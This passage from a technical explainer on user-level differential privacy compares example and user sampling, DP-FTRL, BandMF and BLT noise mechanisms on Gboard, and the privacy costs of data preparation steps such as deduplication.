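z_u · C_u / M = k · z_u · C_u / B with user sampling,

where the subscripts e and u mark each algorithm's own multiplier and clipping bound. User sampling has less noise only if its lower values of z and C make up for the factor k.

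Charles and colleagues conjecture that z_e is at most k times z_u when both algorithms use all of every user's examples and sample at the same rate. They prove a related but weaker statement. If the conjecture is right, example sampling has no more noise than user sampling when each user's gradients are alike. When a user's gradients point in unrelated directions, user sampling usually has less noise, especially at a low ε or with a large compute budget.

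They also tried both algorithms on a toy problem, estimating an average from 256 simulated users with 16 data points each. User sampling with k = 1 roughly matched or beat example sampling in every setting. Increasing k helped when each person's data varied widely, when the budget was large, or when ε was small.

### The effect of k on a model of e-mails

Chua and colleagues tested both algorithms on the Enron corpus, a public collection of e-mails from an American energy company. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, on 240,173 e-mails and treated each sender as one user. The median sender had two e-mails, the average was 13.2, and the maximum was 5,049. (An e-mail to five people counts as five, because the researchers made a separate record for each recipient.)

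The table shows the resulting perplexity, where lower is better. The last row shows training without noise.

| ε | Example sampling, k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | User sampling, k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 | 34.37 | 35.02 | 34.01 |
| 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 | 31.31 | 31.92 | 31.32 |
| 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 | 30.12 | 30.29 | 29.87 |
| No noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 | 22.87 | 19.67 | 18.64 |

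Without noise, using more e-mails per sender always helped. With example sampling under DP, the best cap was 5 e-mails per sender at ε = 1 and ε = 3, and 10 at ε = 8. A higher cap adds more varied text but requires more noise, which is less harmful when ε is large.

Chua and colleagues conclude that a larger k is consistently better for user sampling. Their Enron results don't quite support this, because k = 5 did worse than k = 2 at all three privacy levels. The differences are under one point, so k seems to matter little here.

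They also compared choosing each sender's ten e-mails at random, by length, and by how low a probability the original model assigned them. For user sampling, they also tried joining all of a sender's e-mails into one document and taking random chunks from it.

| E-mails used (k = 10) | Example sampling, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | User sampling, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.23 | 31.45 | 28.51 | 34.22 | 31.85 | 30.22 |
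| Longest | 34.95 | 31.32 | 28.23 | 34.47 | 31.76 | 30.54 |
| Shortest | 35.24 | 31.94 | 28.70 | 35.68 | 32.91 | 31.19 |
| Most surprising | 35.28 | 31.53 | 28.40 | 34.36 | 31.65 | 30.16 |
| Least surprising | 35.28 | 31.62 | 28.58 | 35.02 | 31.53 | 30.71 |
| Random chunks | – | – | – | 34.01 | 31.32 | 29.87 |

With example sampling, keeping the longest e-mails worked best, but it beat a random choice by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The longest e-mails contained about 14% more text on average, which may explain the gain. With user sampling, random chunks worked best at every ε.

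The privacy proof here still holds when e-mails are chosen by length or content, because each e-mail has only one owner. Removing a sender removes that sender's e-mails and doesn't change which e-mails are selected from everyone else. With several owners per e-mail, as in the work of Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, removing one owner could change the selection for others.

After tuning the other settings for each algorithm, Chua and colleagues found that user sampling did better than example sampling on Enron at every ε from 0.5 to 8, but never by more than 0.2 points. Tuning had a far larger effect, lowering user sampling's result at ε = 8 from 29.87 to 28.32. The comparison may be slightly unfair to example sampling, because the program repeated the e-mails of any sender who had fewer than k, and at k = 10 most senders do.

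Perplexity varied even less on a second dataset of 9,600 book summaries, in which each book counted as a "user". It stayed between 26.9 and 27.7 for almost every combination of k, ε and algorithm.

Example sampling was more sensitive than user sampling to the clipping bound C, because single gradients vary more in length than the averages over several examples used in user sampling.

### Choosing k for example sampling

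Charles and colleagues ran much larger experiments. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on public web pages, after removing pages that overlapped with the fine-tuning data, and then fine-tuned it on two datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Training examples | Median per user | Maximum per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow posts | 342,500 people | 135.8 million | 183 | 194,200 |
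| CC-News articles | 7,400 websites | 661,600 | 16 | 24,400 |

Experiments with example sampling covered a wide range of caps at ε = 1, 4, 16 and 64. The best cap was around 128 for Stack Overflow and 16 for CC-News, close to the median number of examples per user in each dataset. The paper therefore recommends setting the cap, k, to the median.

The accounting helps explain why this is reasonable. The noise required depends on the average number of examples in a batch that come from a user with k examples, which is kB divided by the size of the capped dataset. If every user has at least k examples, raising k enlarges the dataset in the same proportion, and the average doesn't change. Raising k requires more noise once many users have fewer than k examples, because the company must add enough noise for a user with k examples even if hardly anyone has that many.

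In the earlier example, 999 people have 20 messages each and one person has 5,000. If batches contain 200 messages on average, a cap of 5 leaves the heavy user with an average of 0.2 messages in each batch. A cap of 20 gives the same average, so the company can keep four times as much text for about the same noise. A cap of 50 raises the average to 0.5, so the company needs roughly 2.5 times the noise to keep 30 more messages than a cap of 20 would.

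The median rule fails on the Enron e-mails, though, where the median of 2 gave the worst result of the three caps at every ε. A cap this low discards most of what the active senders wrote. It makes sense to start from the median but also to try larger caps when the median is only two or three, preferably on public data that resembles the private data.

Any k chosen in advance gives a valid guarantee. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) makes the same point about limits on contributions to usage statistics, where a bad limit reduces accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy. If k is instead the median of users' own counts, it reveals something about those users unless the company computes the median with DP.

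### Choosing k for user sampling

With user sampling, the company must split its budget of B gradients between more users and more examples from each. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, Charles and colleagues found it best to keep k at 1 until a batch had 512 users, and then increase it. At every budget they tried, the best k was at most a tenth of the number of users.

Settings from federated learning are therefore a poor guide to training in a data centre. Earlier experiments on the same posts simulated training on phones, where contacting more users is slow, so they used 256 examples from each of 1,000 users. In a data centre, using 64 examples from each of 4,096 users took about the same amount of computation and produced a better model.

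To avoid training many models, Charles and colleagues propose a rule that predicts the noise:

1. Start with k = 1 and a small number of users M, such as 32.
2. Estimate how much doubling k would shorten the users' averaged gradients. The experiments measured the median length over 128 random users.
3. Calculate how much doubling M would reduce the noise on the average, zC/M. The accounting program supplies the new z.
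4. Double k or M, whichever reduces the noise more.
5. Repeat until kM reaches the budget.

The formula in the 2024 preprint omits the third step's division by M and compares the values of z alone. A company that followed it would never increase M, because doubling k would always look better. Selecting a larger share of users can only raise the z that a given ε requires, while averaging more examples tends to shorten the gradients.

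Including M also explains the results. At first, doubling M nearly halves the noise, because z hardly changes. Doubling k reduces the noise by at most about 29%, even if a person's gradients point in unrelated directions. As batches include a larger share of all users, z rises faster and adding more users helps less, so a larger k eventually becomes worthwhile.

In the experiments, the rule came close to the best possible division of the budget on both datasets. However, the reported ε doesn't cover the second step's use of private gradients.

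### When each algorithm works better

On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every setting, with the largest advantage at low ε and large budgets. On CC-News, user sampling did better in many settings but not all. Both algorithms improved on the original model throughout, so fine-tuning with user-level DP was worthwhile even at ε = 1.

The two accounts of the CC-News exceptions differ. Charles and colleagues report that user sampling did especially well at low ε, but Ganesh and Charles, summarising the version of the study published in 2025, say that example sampling did better when ε was low or little computation was used. Both accounts report that user sampling did better with a lot of computation. At low ε and with little computation, a company should test both algorithms on its own kind of data.

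CC-News has too few websites, which count as users here, for good results with DP, so the researchers calculated the noise for the main experiments as if there were ten times as many. The results at a given ε therefore describe a hypothetical dataset of about 74,000 websites. When the researchers varied this assumed number from 7,417 to 741,700, example sampling benefited more than user sampling from extra users but less from extra computation.

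Researchers have proposed more elaborate forms of user sampling that add less noise when different users' gradients are close together. Chua and colleagues examined one with the best known theoretical guarantee. In most settings, it would have needed less noise only if the distance between most users' gradients was within about a tenth of the clipping bound. On both of their datasets, the typical distance was about equal to the bound.

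*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) still uses simple averaging, but for a different task, learning from the Enron e-mails how much weight to give each of several public datasets. At each step, the program averages over at most a fixed number of e-mails from each selected user and clips the result. Users with fewer e-mails than the limit contribute each of them once.

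### Shuffled batches need a different calculation

The formulas for both algorithms assume that the program draws each example or user independently at every step (Poisson sampling). Most training software instead shuffles the data, splits it into batches of equal size and works through them in order. This is faster for data too large to fit in memory and suits hardware that requires a fixed batch size.

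Both fine-tuning studies shuffled their data but computed ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Charles and colleagues consider this reasonable for comparing algorithms but warn against reporting an ε computed this way for a model trained on real private data.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the error can be, using the example of one pass through the data in 10,000 batches with δ = 10⁻⁶. At a noise multiplier of 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Without any shuffling, ε would be about 11.00, so the shuffle adds almost no privacy. At a multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

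The fixed batch size is part of the problem, because a batch that contains the target's example has room for one fewer of everyone else's. In the worst case, an attacker can use this to work out which batch contains the target's example. With Poisson sampling, the attacker can't learn this from the other examples in a batch.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap remains when training runs for several passes. It also describes a way to do true Poisson sampling on very large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. Many large-scale implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026).

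A company that has to shuffle its data can still report a valid guarantee by claiming no privacy benefit from random sampling. Shuffling never gives weaker privacy than a fixed order, so the company can calculate ε as if the order were fixed and known to the attacker. Because the batches have a fixed size, the privacy definition must compare the dataset with one in which a user's examples are replaced with blank ones rather than removed.

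With this method, k matters even more for example sampling. In one pass, all k of a user's examples might fall in the same batch, which gives ρ = k²/(2z²). If the program shuffles users instead, each user contributes one clipped average per pass, so ρ = 1/(2z²). With z = 5 and k = 10, one pass gives ρ = 2 for shuffled examples and ρ = 0.02 for shuffled users. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the conversion rule turns these into ε ≈ 12.5 and ε ≈ 1.1. Each further pass adds the same ρ.

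## Limiting how often each user takes part

A cap on examples limits how much of a person's text a phone uses in one round of training, but not how many rounds the phone joins. A phone with a cap of 50 messages can join ten rounds and train on the same 50 messages each time. Clipping limits each update to length C, but the ten updates together can move the model by 10C. A formal guarantee therefore requires either hiding which rounds a phone joined or limiting how often it returns.

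### Why the 2020 deployment had no certified ε

The privacy proof for DP-FedAvg, the algorithm Google used in 2020, relies on choosing each round's devices secretly and uniformly at random from a population of known size. If each round uses 20,000 of four million devices, each device has a 0.5% chance of being chosen for a given round.

Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that, under this assumption, ε over 2,000 rounds would have been 9.86 with a population of 2 million devices, 5.36 with 4 million and 3.27 with 10 million. They set δ to N^(−1.1) for a population of N, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ for 4 million. Without random sampling, an average phone's ten rounds would give ε ≈ 31 at the same δ, so most of the protection in these figures comes from the sampling.

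The server cannot sample phones this way because it can pick at random only from those that are connected. Phones connect only when they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so a phone that charges at home every night is available far more often than one that doesn't. Google's load-control system, pace steering, also limits how many phones connect and gives lower priority to those that have just taken part. (The planted test devices were exempt.) If 40,000 phones are connected and the server needs 20,000, each has a 50% chance of being picked, a hundred times what the calculation assumes.

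The size of the population is also uncertain. If only half of the estimated four million phones ever connected, ε would be 9.86, even if participants were chosen from them perfectly at random. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore presented the figures as hypothetical.

McMahan and Thakurta describe an extreme case where a round needs 1,000 devices and exactly 1,000 are available. The server can include all of them, which makes the selection no longer random, or stop training until more connect. Researchers had proposed random check-ins, in which phones randomise their own participation, but this would have required complex changes to Google's system and still needed many available phones.

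### Noise that cancels between rounds

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader (DP-FTRL), an algorithm whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on random participation. It needs only a limit on how many times each device takes part and a minimum gap between those times.

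The algorithm exploits the fact that a model in training is its starting point plus the running total of all updates so far. The noise in that total matters more than the noise in any single update. If the server adds independent noise in every round, the total after 1,900 rounds contains 1,900 separate noises. DP-FTRL reduces this number with a binary tree. For a run of eight rounds, it works as follows:

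1. *Build the tree.* The eight rounds are the leaves. Above them are nodes for rounds 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then nodes for 1–4 and 5–8, and at the top a node for 1–8. Each node holds the sum of the clipped updates from its rounds.
2. *Add noise.* The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each node, once.
3. *Compute running totals.* The server builds each total from as few nodes as possible. The total after round 3 uses the nodes for 1–2 and 3, and the total after round 4 uses only the node for 1–4.
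4. *Update the model.* The server moves the model to match the latest total.

Moving from round 3 to round 4 removes the noise of two nodes and adds the noise of one, so the noise in each step partly cancels earlier noise.

After 1,900 rounds, the running total is the sum of seven nodes, because 1,900 = 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 64 + 32 + 8 + 4. It therefore contains seven noise terms instead of 1,900. Each participation affects several nodes, though, so the noise on every node has to be larger. Even so, the noise in the final total is about a fifth of what independent noise in each round would produce for the same privacy loss from one participation.

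Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL was more accurate than training with independent noise and no random sampling at every privacy level they tested. It was also more accurate than training with random sampling at high ε, and could match it at low ε with somewhat more computation.

### The cost of one participation

When a phone joins one round, its update enters the leaf for that round and every node above it. Because of clipping, the update changes each of these nodes by at most C. Each node has noise of standard deviation zC, so each affected node adds 1/(2z²) to ρ.

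A tree for T rounds has ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 1 levels, where the brackets mean rounding up. One participation therefore costs at most

ρ = (⌈log₂ T⌉ + 1) / (2z²).

Google trained its 2023 Spanish next-word model for 1,900 rounds with z = 7. The tree has 12 levels, so one participation adds 12/98 ≈ 0.12 to the privacy loss. The exact figure is slightly lower because the top node covers 2,048 rounds and training stopped before completing it. Kairouz and colleagues' bound of ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ nodes excludes that node, which gives 11/98 ≈ 0.11.

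### Why close participations cost more

If a phone returns, some nodes may contain two or more of its updates. A node with c of them can move by up to cC, which costs c²/(2z²). The total for the phone is

ρ = (1/(2z²)) · Σ c²,

where the sum runs over all completed nodes. The accounting program searches the patterns that the maximum number of participations and the minimum gap allow, and reports the most expensive one. The first published version of DP-FTRL got this calculation wrong by overlooking that one user can contribute repeatedly to the same node. Kairouz and colleagues corrected it in December 2021.

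In the Spanish run, no phone joined more than three rounds, and at least 526 rounds separated any two participations. With such a wide gap, the participations hardly interact, so the total privacy loss is close to three times that of a single participation. Tripling the loss from one participation would give about 0.34, and Xu and colleagues report 0.35. In the worst case, two participations fall within the first 1,024 rounds and share only the node that covers all of those rounds. Each of the two affects ten nodes that the other does not, the shared node counts as 2² = 4, and the later third participation affects ten nodes. The sum is 34, and 34/98 ≈ 0.35.

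Portuguese in Portugal was much less favourable. Training took only 530 rounds, but some phones joined eight of them, with a minimum gap of 54 rounds. Eight separate participations would give a privacy loss of at most 80/98 ≈ 0.82, but Xu and colleagues report 1.86. Joining in rounds 0, 54, 108, 192, 246, 384, 438 and 492, counting the first round as 0, produces that figure.

| Rounds covered by a node | Participations in each affected node | Sum of squares |
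|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 64 |
| 256 | 5, 3 | 34 |
| 128 | 3, 2, 3 | 22 |
| 64 | 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 14 |
| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 | 1 in each of eight nodes per level | 48 |

The squares add up to 182, and 182/98 ≈ 1.86. The node for the first 512 rounds accounts for more than a third of the sum because it contains all eight participations.

A run that ended before round 512 would have avoided that part of the privacy loss. Google trained its Portuguese re-ranking model for 430 rounds, with the same gap of 54. Some phones joined seven rounds, one fewer than in the longer run, but ρ was 0.99. Checking whether the last few rounds complete a large node is therefore useful when planning a run's length.

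### A timer on each phone

Google uses a timer on each phone to enforce a minimum time between the phone's contributions to the same model. The phone keeps a record of the models it has helped train, so the server doesn't need to decide which phones are eligible.

The timer is set in hours, but the privacy calculation uses the minimum number of rounds between a user's contributions. For Spanish, a 24-hour timer produced a minimum gap of 313 rounds in 2022. Google increased the timer to 144 hours in 2023, and the gap rose to 526 rounds. The timer was six times as long but the gap only 1.7 times as long, so rounds evidently took much longer, probably because fewer phones were eligible at any moment. Google lengthens timers in steps of 24 hours because phones tend to be available at the same times each day.

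The number of phones limits how long each one can wait between the rounds it takes part in. If each round needs 6,500 devices and the population is 4.21 million, as Google estimated for Spanish in Spain, the longest wait every phone can have is 4.21 million/6,500 ≈ 647 rounds. For Portugal, with an estimated 830,000 devices, the limit is about 127. If the timer is set to a longer wait, the server will not have enough eligible phones, and training may stop.

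Using fewer devices per round would allow a longer gap between a device's participations, but would require a smaller noise multiplier, z, to keep the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared 500 devices at z = 0.54 with 6,500 devices at z = 7 on more than three Gboard tasks. Final accuracy was about the same, or slightly better with more devices. Raising z thirteenfold reduces the privacy loss from one participation 169-fold. The larger rounds also cut the longest possible gap to a thirteenth, so phones may have to return more often, but the extra noise usually outweighs this.

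*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) compares two models from Brazil, each trained for 2,000 rounds. With 6,500 devices per round, no phone took part more than once, and ρ was 0.0223. With 12,000 devices per round and nearly twice the noise multiplier, some phones took part twice, yet ρ fell to 0.0140, a stronger privacy guarantee. Accuracy was 13.86% with the smaller rounds and 13.96% with the larger ones, a difference within the normal variation between rounds. The stronger guarantee required nearly twice as much computation on users' phones.

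### Counting participations after training

The timer setting alone doesn't determine ρ, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds will fit into 144 hours. After training, Google works out the smallest gap and the largest number of participations that occurred, and uses these in the accounting.

Phones can take part fewer times than the gap allows. In the Spanish run of 1,900 rounds, a phone could have joined four times with gaps of 526, for example in rounds 0, 526, 1,052 and 1,578. That would have raised ρ to about 0.44, but no phone joined four times, so Google could report 0.35.

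This is consistent with Google's definition of DP, which compares a training run with one in which a phone joins the same rounds but its updates are all zeros. The guarantee therefore hides the updates computed from the owner's typing, but not when the phone connected. This is a reasonable choice for typed text, because what people type is usually much more sensitive than when their phones charge.

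If someone modifies a phone to ignore the timer, the other phones keep their privacy guarantees, because the noise that protects them doesn't depend on how the modified phone behaves.

### Converting ρ to ε

The rule given earlier, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), holds for any procedure that satisfies ρ-zCDP. DP-FTRL allows a tighter calculation because the whole run is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise once to a long list of node values. With μ = √(2ρ) and Φ(x) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, the exact relation is

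δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

An accounting program fixes δ and searches for the ε that satisfies the exact equation. For ρ = 0.35 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 5.4, whereas the general rule gives 6.0. The difference grows with ρ. At ρ = 1.86, the exact equation gives 13.7 and the general rule about 15.

The table shows some of Gboard's published guarantees for 2022 and 2023, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Every model used DP-FTRL with 6,500 devices per round.

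| Model | Rounds | Timer | Minimum gap | Most participations | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain), next word, 2022 | 2,000 | 24 h | 313 | – | 0.81 | 8.9 |
| Spanish (Spain), next word, 2023 | 1,900 | 144 h | 526 | 3 | 0.35 | 5.37 |
| English (US), next word, 2023 | 1,360 | 144 h | 622 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.49 |
| Portuguese (Portugal), next word | 530 | 48 h | 54 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.69 |
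| Russian, re-ranking | 870 | 48 h | 327 | 3 | 0.32 | 5.13 |
| French, re-ranking | 1,300 | 72 h | 290 | 4 | 0.61 | 7.31 |
| German, re-ranking | 1,170 | 48 h | 206 | 5 | 0.89 | 9.01 |
| Portuguese (Portugal), re-ranking | 430 | 48 h | 54 | 7 | 0.99 | 9.56 |

The 8.9 in the first row seems to come from a slightly looser calculation than the others. The exact relation gives about 8.5 for ρ = 0.81.

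Participation limits explain much of the variation in ρ. An earlier US English model, trained for 2,800 rounds with a 48-hour timer, had ρ = 1.31 because some phones joined seven times. Its replacement needed half as many rounds, and no phone joined more than twice, which reduced ρ to 0.25. Zhang and colleagues report that the two models were equally useful in live tests, and credit both better pretraining and the stricter participation policy.

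Most models could have had stronger guarantees with better scheduling. For Portuguese in Brazil, with an estimated 16.6 million devices, the longest possible gap was about 2,550 rounds, but the 2023 next-word model achieved 909. Xu and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to the difficulty of estimating the population and controlling when phones join.

### Choosing the noise pattern by optimisation

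A binary tree is only one way to make noise cancel between rounds, and not the best. Later mechanisms let a program search for a better pattern. Let X be a table with one row per round, containing the sum of that round's clipped updates. Let A be the matrix that turns these rows into running totals. Matrix factorisation splits A into two matrices, A = BC, adds noise Z to CX, and multiplies the result by B:

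B(CX + Z) = A(X + C⁻¹Z).

The right-hand side shows what this means for training. Each round's update receives noise from C⁻¹Z, a mixture of fresh noise and noise from earlier rounds. Negative entries in C⁻¹ cancel some of the earlier noise. (C here is a matrix, not the clipping bound.)

Let u be a list with a 1 for each round a phone joined and a 0 for every other round. If the noise in Z has standard deviation z times the clipping bound, then the privacy loss is ρ = ‖Cu‖²/(2z²), where u is the list that gives the largest ρ under the participation limits. In the tree mechanism, C has a row for each node, and ‖Cu‖² is the same sum of squares as before.

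BandMF, the first version that Google used on phones, sets all entries of C to zero except those in a band along the diagonal. If a phone's participations are at least as far apart as the band is wide, no two of them affect the same entry of CX. Their privacy losses then add up, without the extra loss that shared nodes caused for the Portuguese phones.

For one production model, replacing the tree with BandMF reduced ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with other settings unchanged. Xu and Zhang reported in February 2024 that matrix factorisation had also lowered ε for the Spanish next-word model in Spain from 5.37 to 3.42, without more devices per round. By then Google had launched more than 30 Gboard language models with guarantees from ε = 0.994 to 13.69. The strongest guarantees were for a Portuguese model in Brazil and a Spanish model in several Latin American countries. The Brazilian model was trained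 for 2,000 rounds over 14 days, with over 12,000 devices per round and each phone allowed to join at most twice.

BandMF requires engineers to estimate the number of rounds and the minimum gap before training, because both are inputs to the program that chooses C. If the real gap is shorter than the band, participations overlap and the guarantee quickly gets worse. The server must also store a copy of the noise for every round in the band. For a model with 6.4 million parameters and a band of 400 rounds, that is 2.56 billion numbers.

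### Gboard's newer guarantees

The BLT mechanism (buffered linear Toeplitz) avoids most of these problems. Instead of storing hundreds of past noises, the server keeps a few running summaries, called buffers. In each round it does the following:

1. Draw fresh Gaussian noise.
2. Subtract a weighted sum of the buffers, and add the result to the round's update.
3. Shrink each buffer by its own fixed factor, then add the noise just used in step 2 to it.

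Four buffers were enough for Gboard, so four weights and four shrinking factors define the whole mechanism. The program still chooses these values for an expected gap between a user's contributions, but a wrong guess about the gap does less harm than with BandMF, and training can continue past the planned number of rounds.

McMahan and colleagues first compared the mechanisms on Stack Overflow posts, training for 2,052 rounds with six participations per user and a gap of 342 rounds between them. At ε = 2, the model predicted 22.5% of words correctly with an improved tree, 23.1% with BLT and 23.2% with BandMF. BandMF had an advantage because its design matched the gap and the number of rounds exactly.

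The gap is harder to predict on real phones. For a Spanish model in Spain, the team designed both BLT and BandMF for a gap of 400, but the actual gap was about 300. After 1,280 rounds, ρ was 0.16 with BLT and 0.29 with BandMF, and accuracy was nearly the same. BLT can be compared clearly with the older tree mechanism on an Indonesian model, because the participation limits were almost identical. After 2,350 rounds with at most five participations, ρ was 0.94 with the tree and 0.20 with BLT, and accuracy was again about the same.

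The table shows the re-ranking models that Google launched with BLT, according to the May 2025 version of the paper. The earlier figures are for the tree mechanism.

| Model | Earlier ε | New ρ | New ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | – | 0.022 | 1.23 |
| Indonesian | no DP | 0.099 | 2.74 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 9.01 | 0.202 | 4.0 |
| English | – | 0.29 | 4.84 |
| Spanish (Argentina) | – | 0.392 | 5.73 |
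| Spanish (other Latin American countries) | – | 0.54 | 6.84 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 9.56 | 0.749 | 8.19 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | – | 1.39 | 11.58 |

Portugal's guarantee improved only a little because the better mechanism couldn't make up for its small population. A large population isn't enough on its own either. Google had estimated Mexico's at almost 10 million devices, more than twice Spain's, but the Mexican model has the weakest guarantee in the table.

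By May 2025, Google had replaced every Gboard language model trained by federated learning with one trained under DP. The newest published privacy guarantee is ρ = 0.215, for the English model trained in trusted execution environments.

### Combining a minimum gap with random sampling

In a data centre, a company can use correlated noise and random sampling together. The privacy accounting is difficult because correlated noise links the training rounds, which standard methods treat separately.

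The original sampling scheme for BandMF divides the data into b groups, where b is the width of the band, and samples from one group per round in rotation. This guarantees that any two uses of the same example are at least b rounds apart. But each group contains only 1/b of the data, so the program has to pick each example with b times the probability to fill a batch, which makes it easier to guess who took part.

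Dong and Ganesh (2026) propose a simpler rule in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*. In every round, the program picks each available example with probability p, and a picked example is unavailable for the next b − 1 rounds. All other examples remain available, so an attacker has more possibilities to consider.

The number of possible participation patterns grows exponentially with the number of rounds, which rules out checking them one by one. Dong and Ganesh instead estimate δ by simulating many runs, using the fact that an example's availability depends only on how recently the program picked it. In their experiments, the new rule did better than rotation at high ε, but the estimate needs a safety margin, which made the new rule do worse than rotation at low ε.

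The rule also works for e-mails with several owners. Rotation is hard to apply to them because each person's e-mails would have to be in one group, so people who share an e-mail would have to be in the same group. Dong and Ganesh report significant improvements from their rule when they fine-tuned a model on research papers with several authors.

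## Adding up the privacy cost of the whole pipeline

Gboard's published guarantees, such as ε = 5.37 for the Spanish next-word model of 2023, each cover one training run. But a company may also use people's text before training starts, to compile a word list, choose a per-user contribution limit or remove duplicates. A guarantee for the whole pipeline has to cover those steps too. Some of them add no privacy loss, some add a known amount that the company can include in the total, and some leave the pipeline with no guarantee.

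### Which preparation steps are free

A preparation step adds nothing to the privacy loss if it transforms each user's data separately, by a rule that ignores everyone else's data.

The proof is short. Let D contain the data of n users, x₁ to xₙ, and let f be the rule. The prepared dataset F(D) consists of f(x₁) to f(xₙ). If D′ is D without user i, then F(D′) is F(D) without f(xᵢ). Two datasets that differ by one user therefore still differ by one user after preparation. If the training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, its definition applies to this pair:

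Pr[A(F(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(F(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

This inequality is the same guarantee, applied to preparation and training together. If the rule is random, as when it keeps k random messages per user, the inequality holds for each fixed set of the users' random choices, so it also holds on average over those choices.

To apply the test, imagine that one user leaves and ask whether anybody else's prepared text could change.

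| Preparation step | Effect on other users' text when one user leaves | Free? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words that aren't on a public list | None | Yes |
| Keep k random messages per user, with k set in advance | None | Yes |
| Remove repeats within each user's own messages | None | Yes |
| Compile the word list from everyone's messages | A word may drop off the list and become a placeholder in every message | No |
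| Set k to the median number of messages per user | The median may move, which changes how much the pipeline keeps from others | No |
| Remove duplicates across users | Another user's copy may reappear | No |
| Join different users' texts into sequences of fixed length | Every later sequence may start at a different word | No |

E-mails with several owners also fail the test, which is why Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues needed a different privacy definition for them.

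A more general version of the test tracks how much two datasets can differ after each transformation. *DPolicy* (2025) describes a framework in which each transformation has a stability, meaning that datasets that differ by at most d_in before it differ by at most d_out after it. If two datasets differ by one user, they still differ by at most one user after their text is mapped to a public list. Capping each user at k examples then limits the difference to k examples, which is the number used in the accounting for example sampling.

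Software can do this bookkeeping. *SafeTab-H* (2025) describes the program the US Census Bureau used to produce some of its 2020 household tables. The program tracks stability through every transformation and adds noise to match. The Bureau also fixed the list of population groups without consulting the confidential records, so a group's presence in the tables doesn't reveal whether anyone belongs to it. Similarly, a rare word's presence in a public word list doesn't reveal whether any user wrote it.

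### When a step fails the test

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing duplicates can ruin a DP guarantee, even though it makes models less likely to memorise repeated text. The researchers picked a target from a collection of small images and added 256 images that each resembled the target but not one another. The near-duplicate filter deleted the added images when the target was present and kept them all when it was absent. One image's presence therefore changed 256 training examples, while the noise was only large enough to hide a change to one.

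They then trained models with DP on both versions and tried to tell them apart. When the standard accounting gave an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, the attack showed that the true value was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. The attacker must be able to plant data, but DP is supposed to hold against such an attacker. A company can instead remove duplicates only within each user's messages, and a per-user cap then limits what any one person repeats.

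The same problem can arise during federated learning. FoolsGold, a defence against malicious participants, shrinks updates that resemble each other. Debenedetti and colleagues joined a small simulated training run using photos of the same person who appeared in the target device's photos. By checking whether the model learned from their photos, they could tell with 85% accuracy whether the target had taken part, compared with 67.5% for an attack that didn't exploit FoolsGold. Clipping avoids this problem because it scales each update based only on that update.

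Steps after training add no further privacy loss only if they don't use the private data again. Some companies add a filter that stops a model from repeating its training text word for word. The filter has to use that text, so the model's differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover it. Debenedetti and colleagues put 1,000 private keys into a filter of this kind without training the model on them. They recovered about 90% of the keys by observing which outputs the filter blocked.

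### What can be rescued

Sometimes a shared preparation step changes everyone's data, but only slightly. In *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) bound the privacy loss that such steps add. Their bound depends on the number of other records that can change when one record is replaced, multiplied by the furthest any of them can move.

Suppose a table has n records, p of them with a missing value, and a program fills each gap with the average of the known values. Replacing one record can change all p filled-in values, but each moves by at most 2/(n − p). For a simple statistic released with Laplace noise, ε grows by a factor of 1 + 2p/(n − p). With 10,000 records and 100 gaps, ε increases by 2%.

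Deduplication weakens the privacy guarantee much more because it deletes records instead of changing them slightly. If the largest cluster of near-duplicates contains b records, ε is multiplied by 1 + 2b, so a cluster of ten turns ε = 1 into ε = 21. Hu and colleagues describe the typical added privacy loss from the steps they studied as minimal, but for deduplication this is true only in the sense that the factor doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

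These bounds also assume something about the data, for example that no cluster has more than b members. A DP guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has tampered with. Hu and colleagues repair this with a method called propose-test-release:

1. *Propose.* The company states the property it relies on.
2. *Test.* A program calculates how many records would have to change before the property failed, and adds noise to that number.
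3. *Release or refuse.* If the noisy number is large enough, training goes ahead. Otherwise the program outputs nothing.

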